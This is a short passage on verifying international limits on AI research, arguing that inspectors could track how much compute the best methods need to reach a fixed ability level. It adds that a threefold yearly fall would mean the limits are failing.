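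Limits on research would be the hardest to check. Inspectors could regularly measure how much compute the best known methods need to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount kept falling threefold a year, the limits would not be working, and the agreement would hold for only a few more years even if every chip were accounted for.
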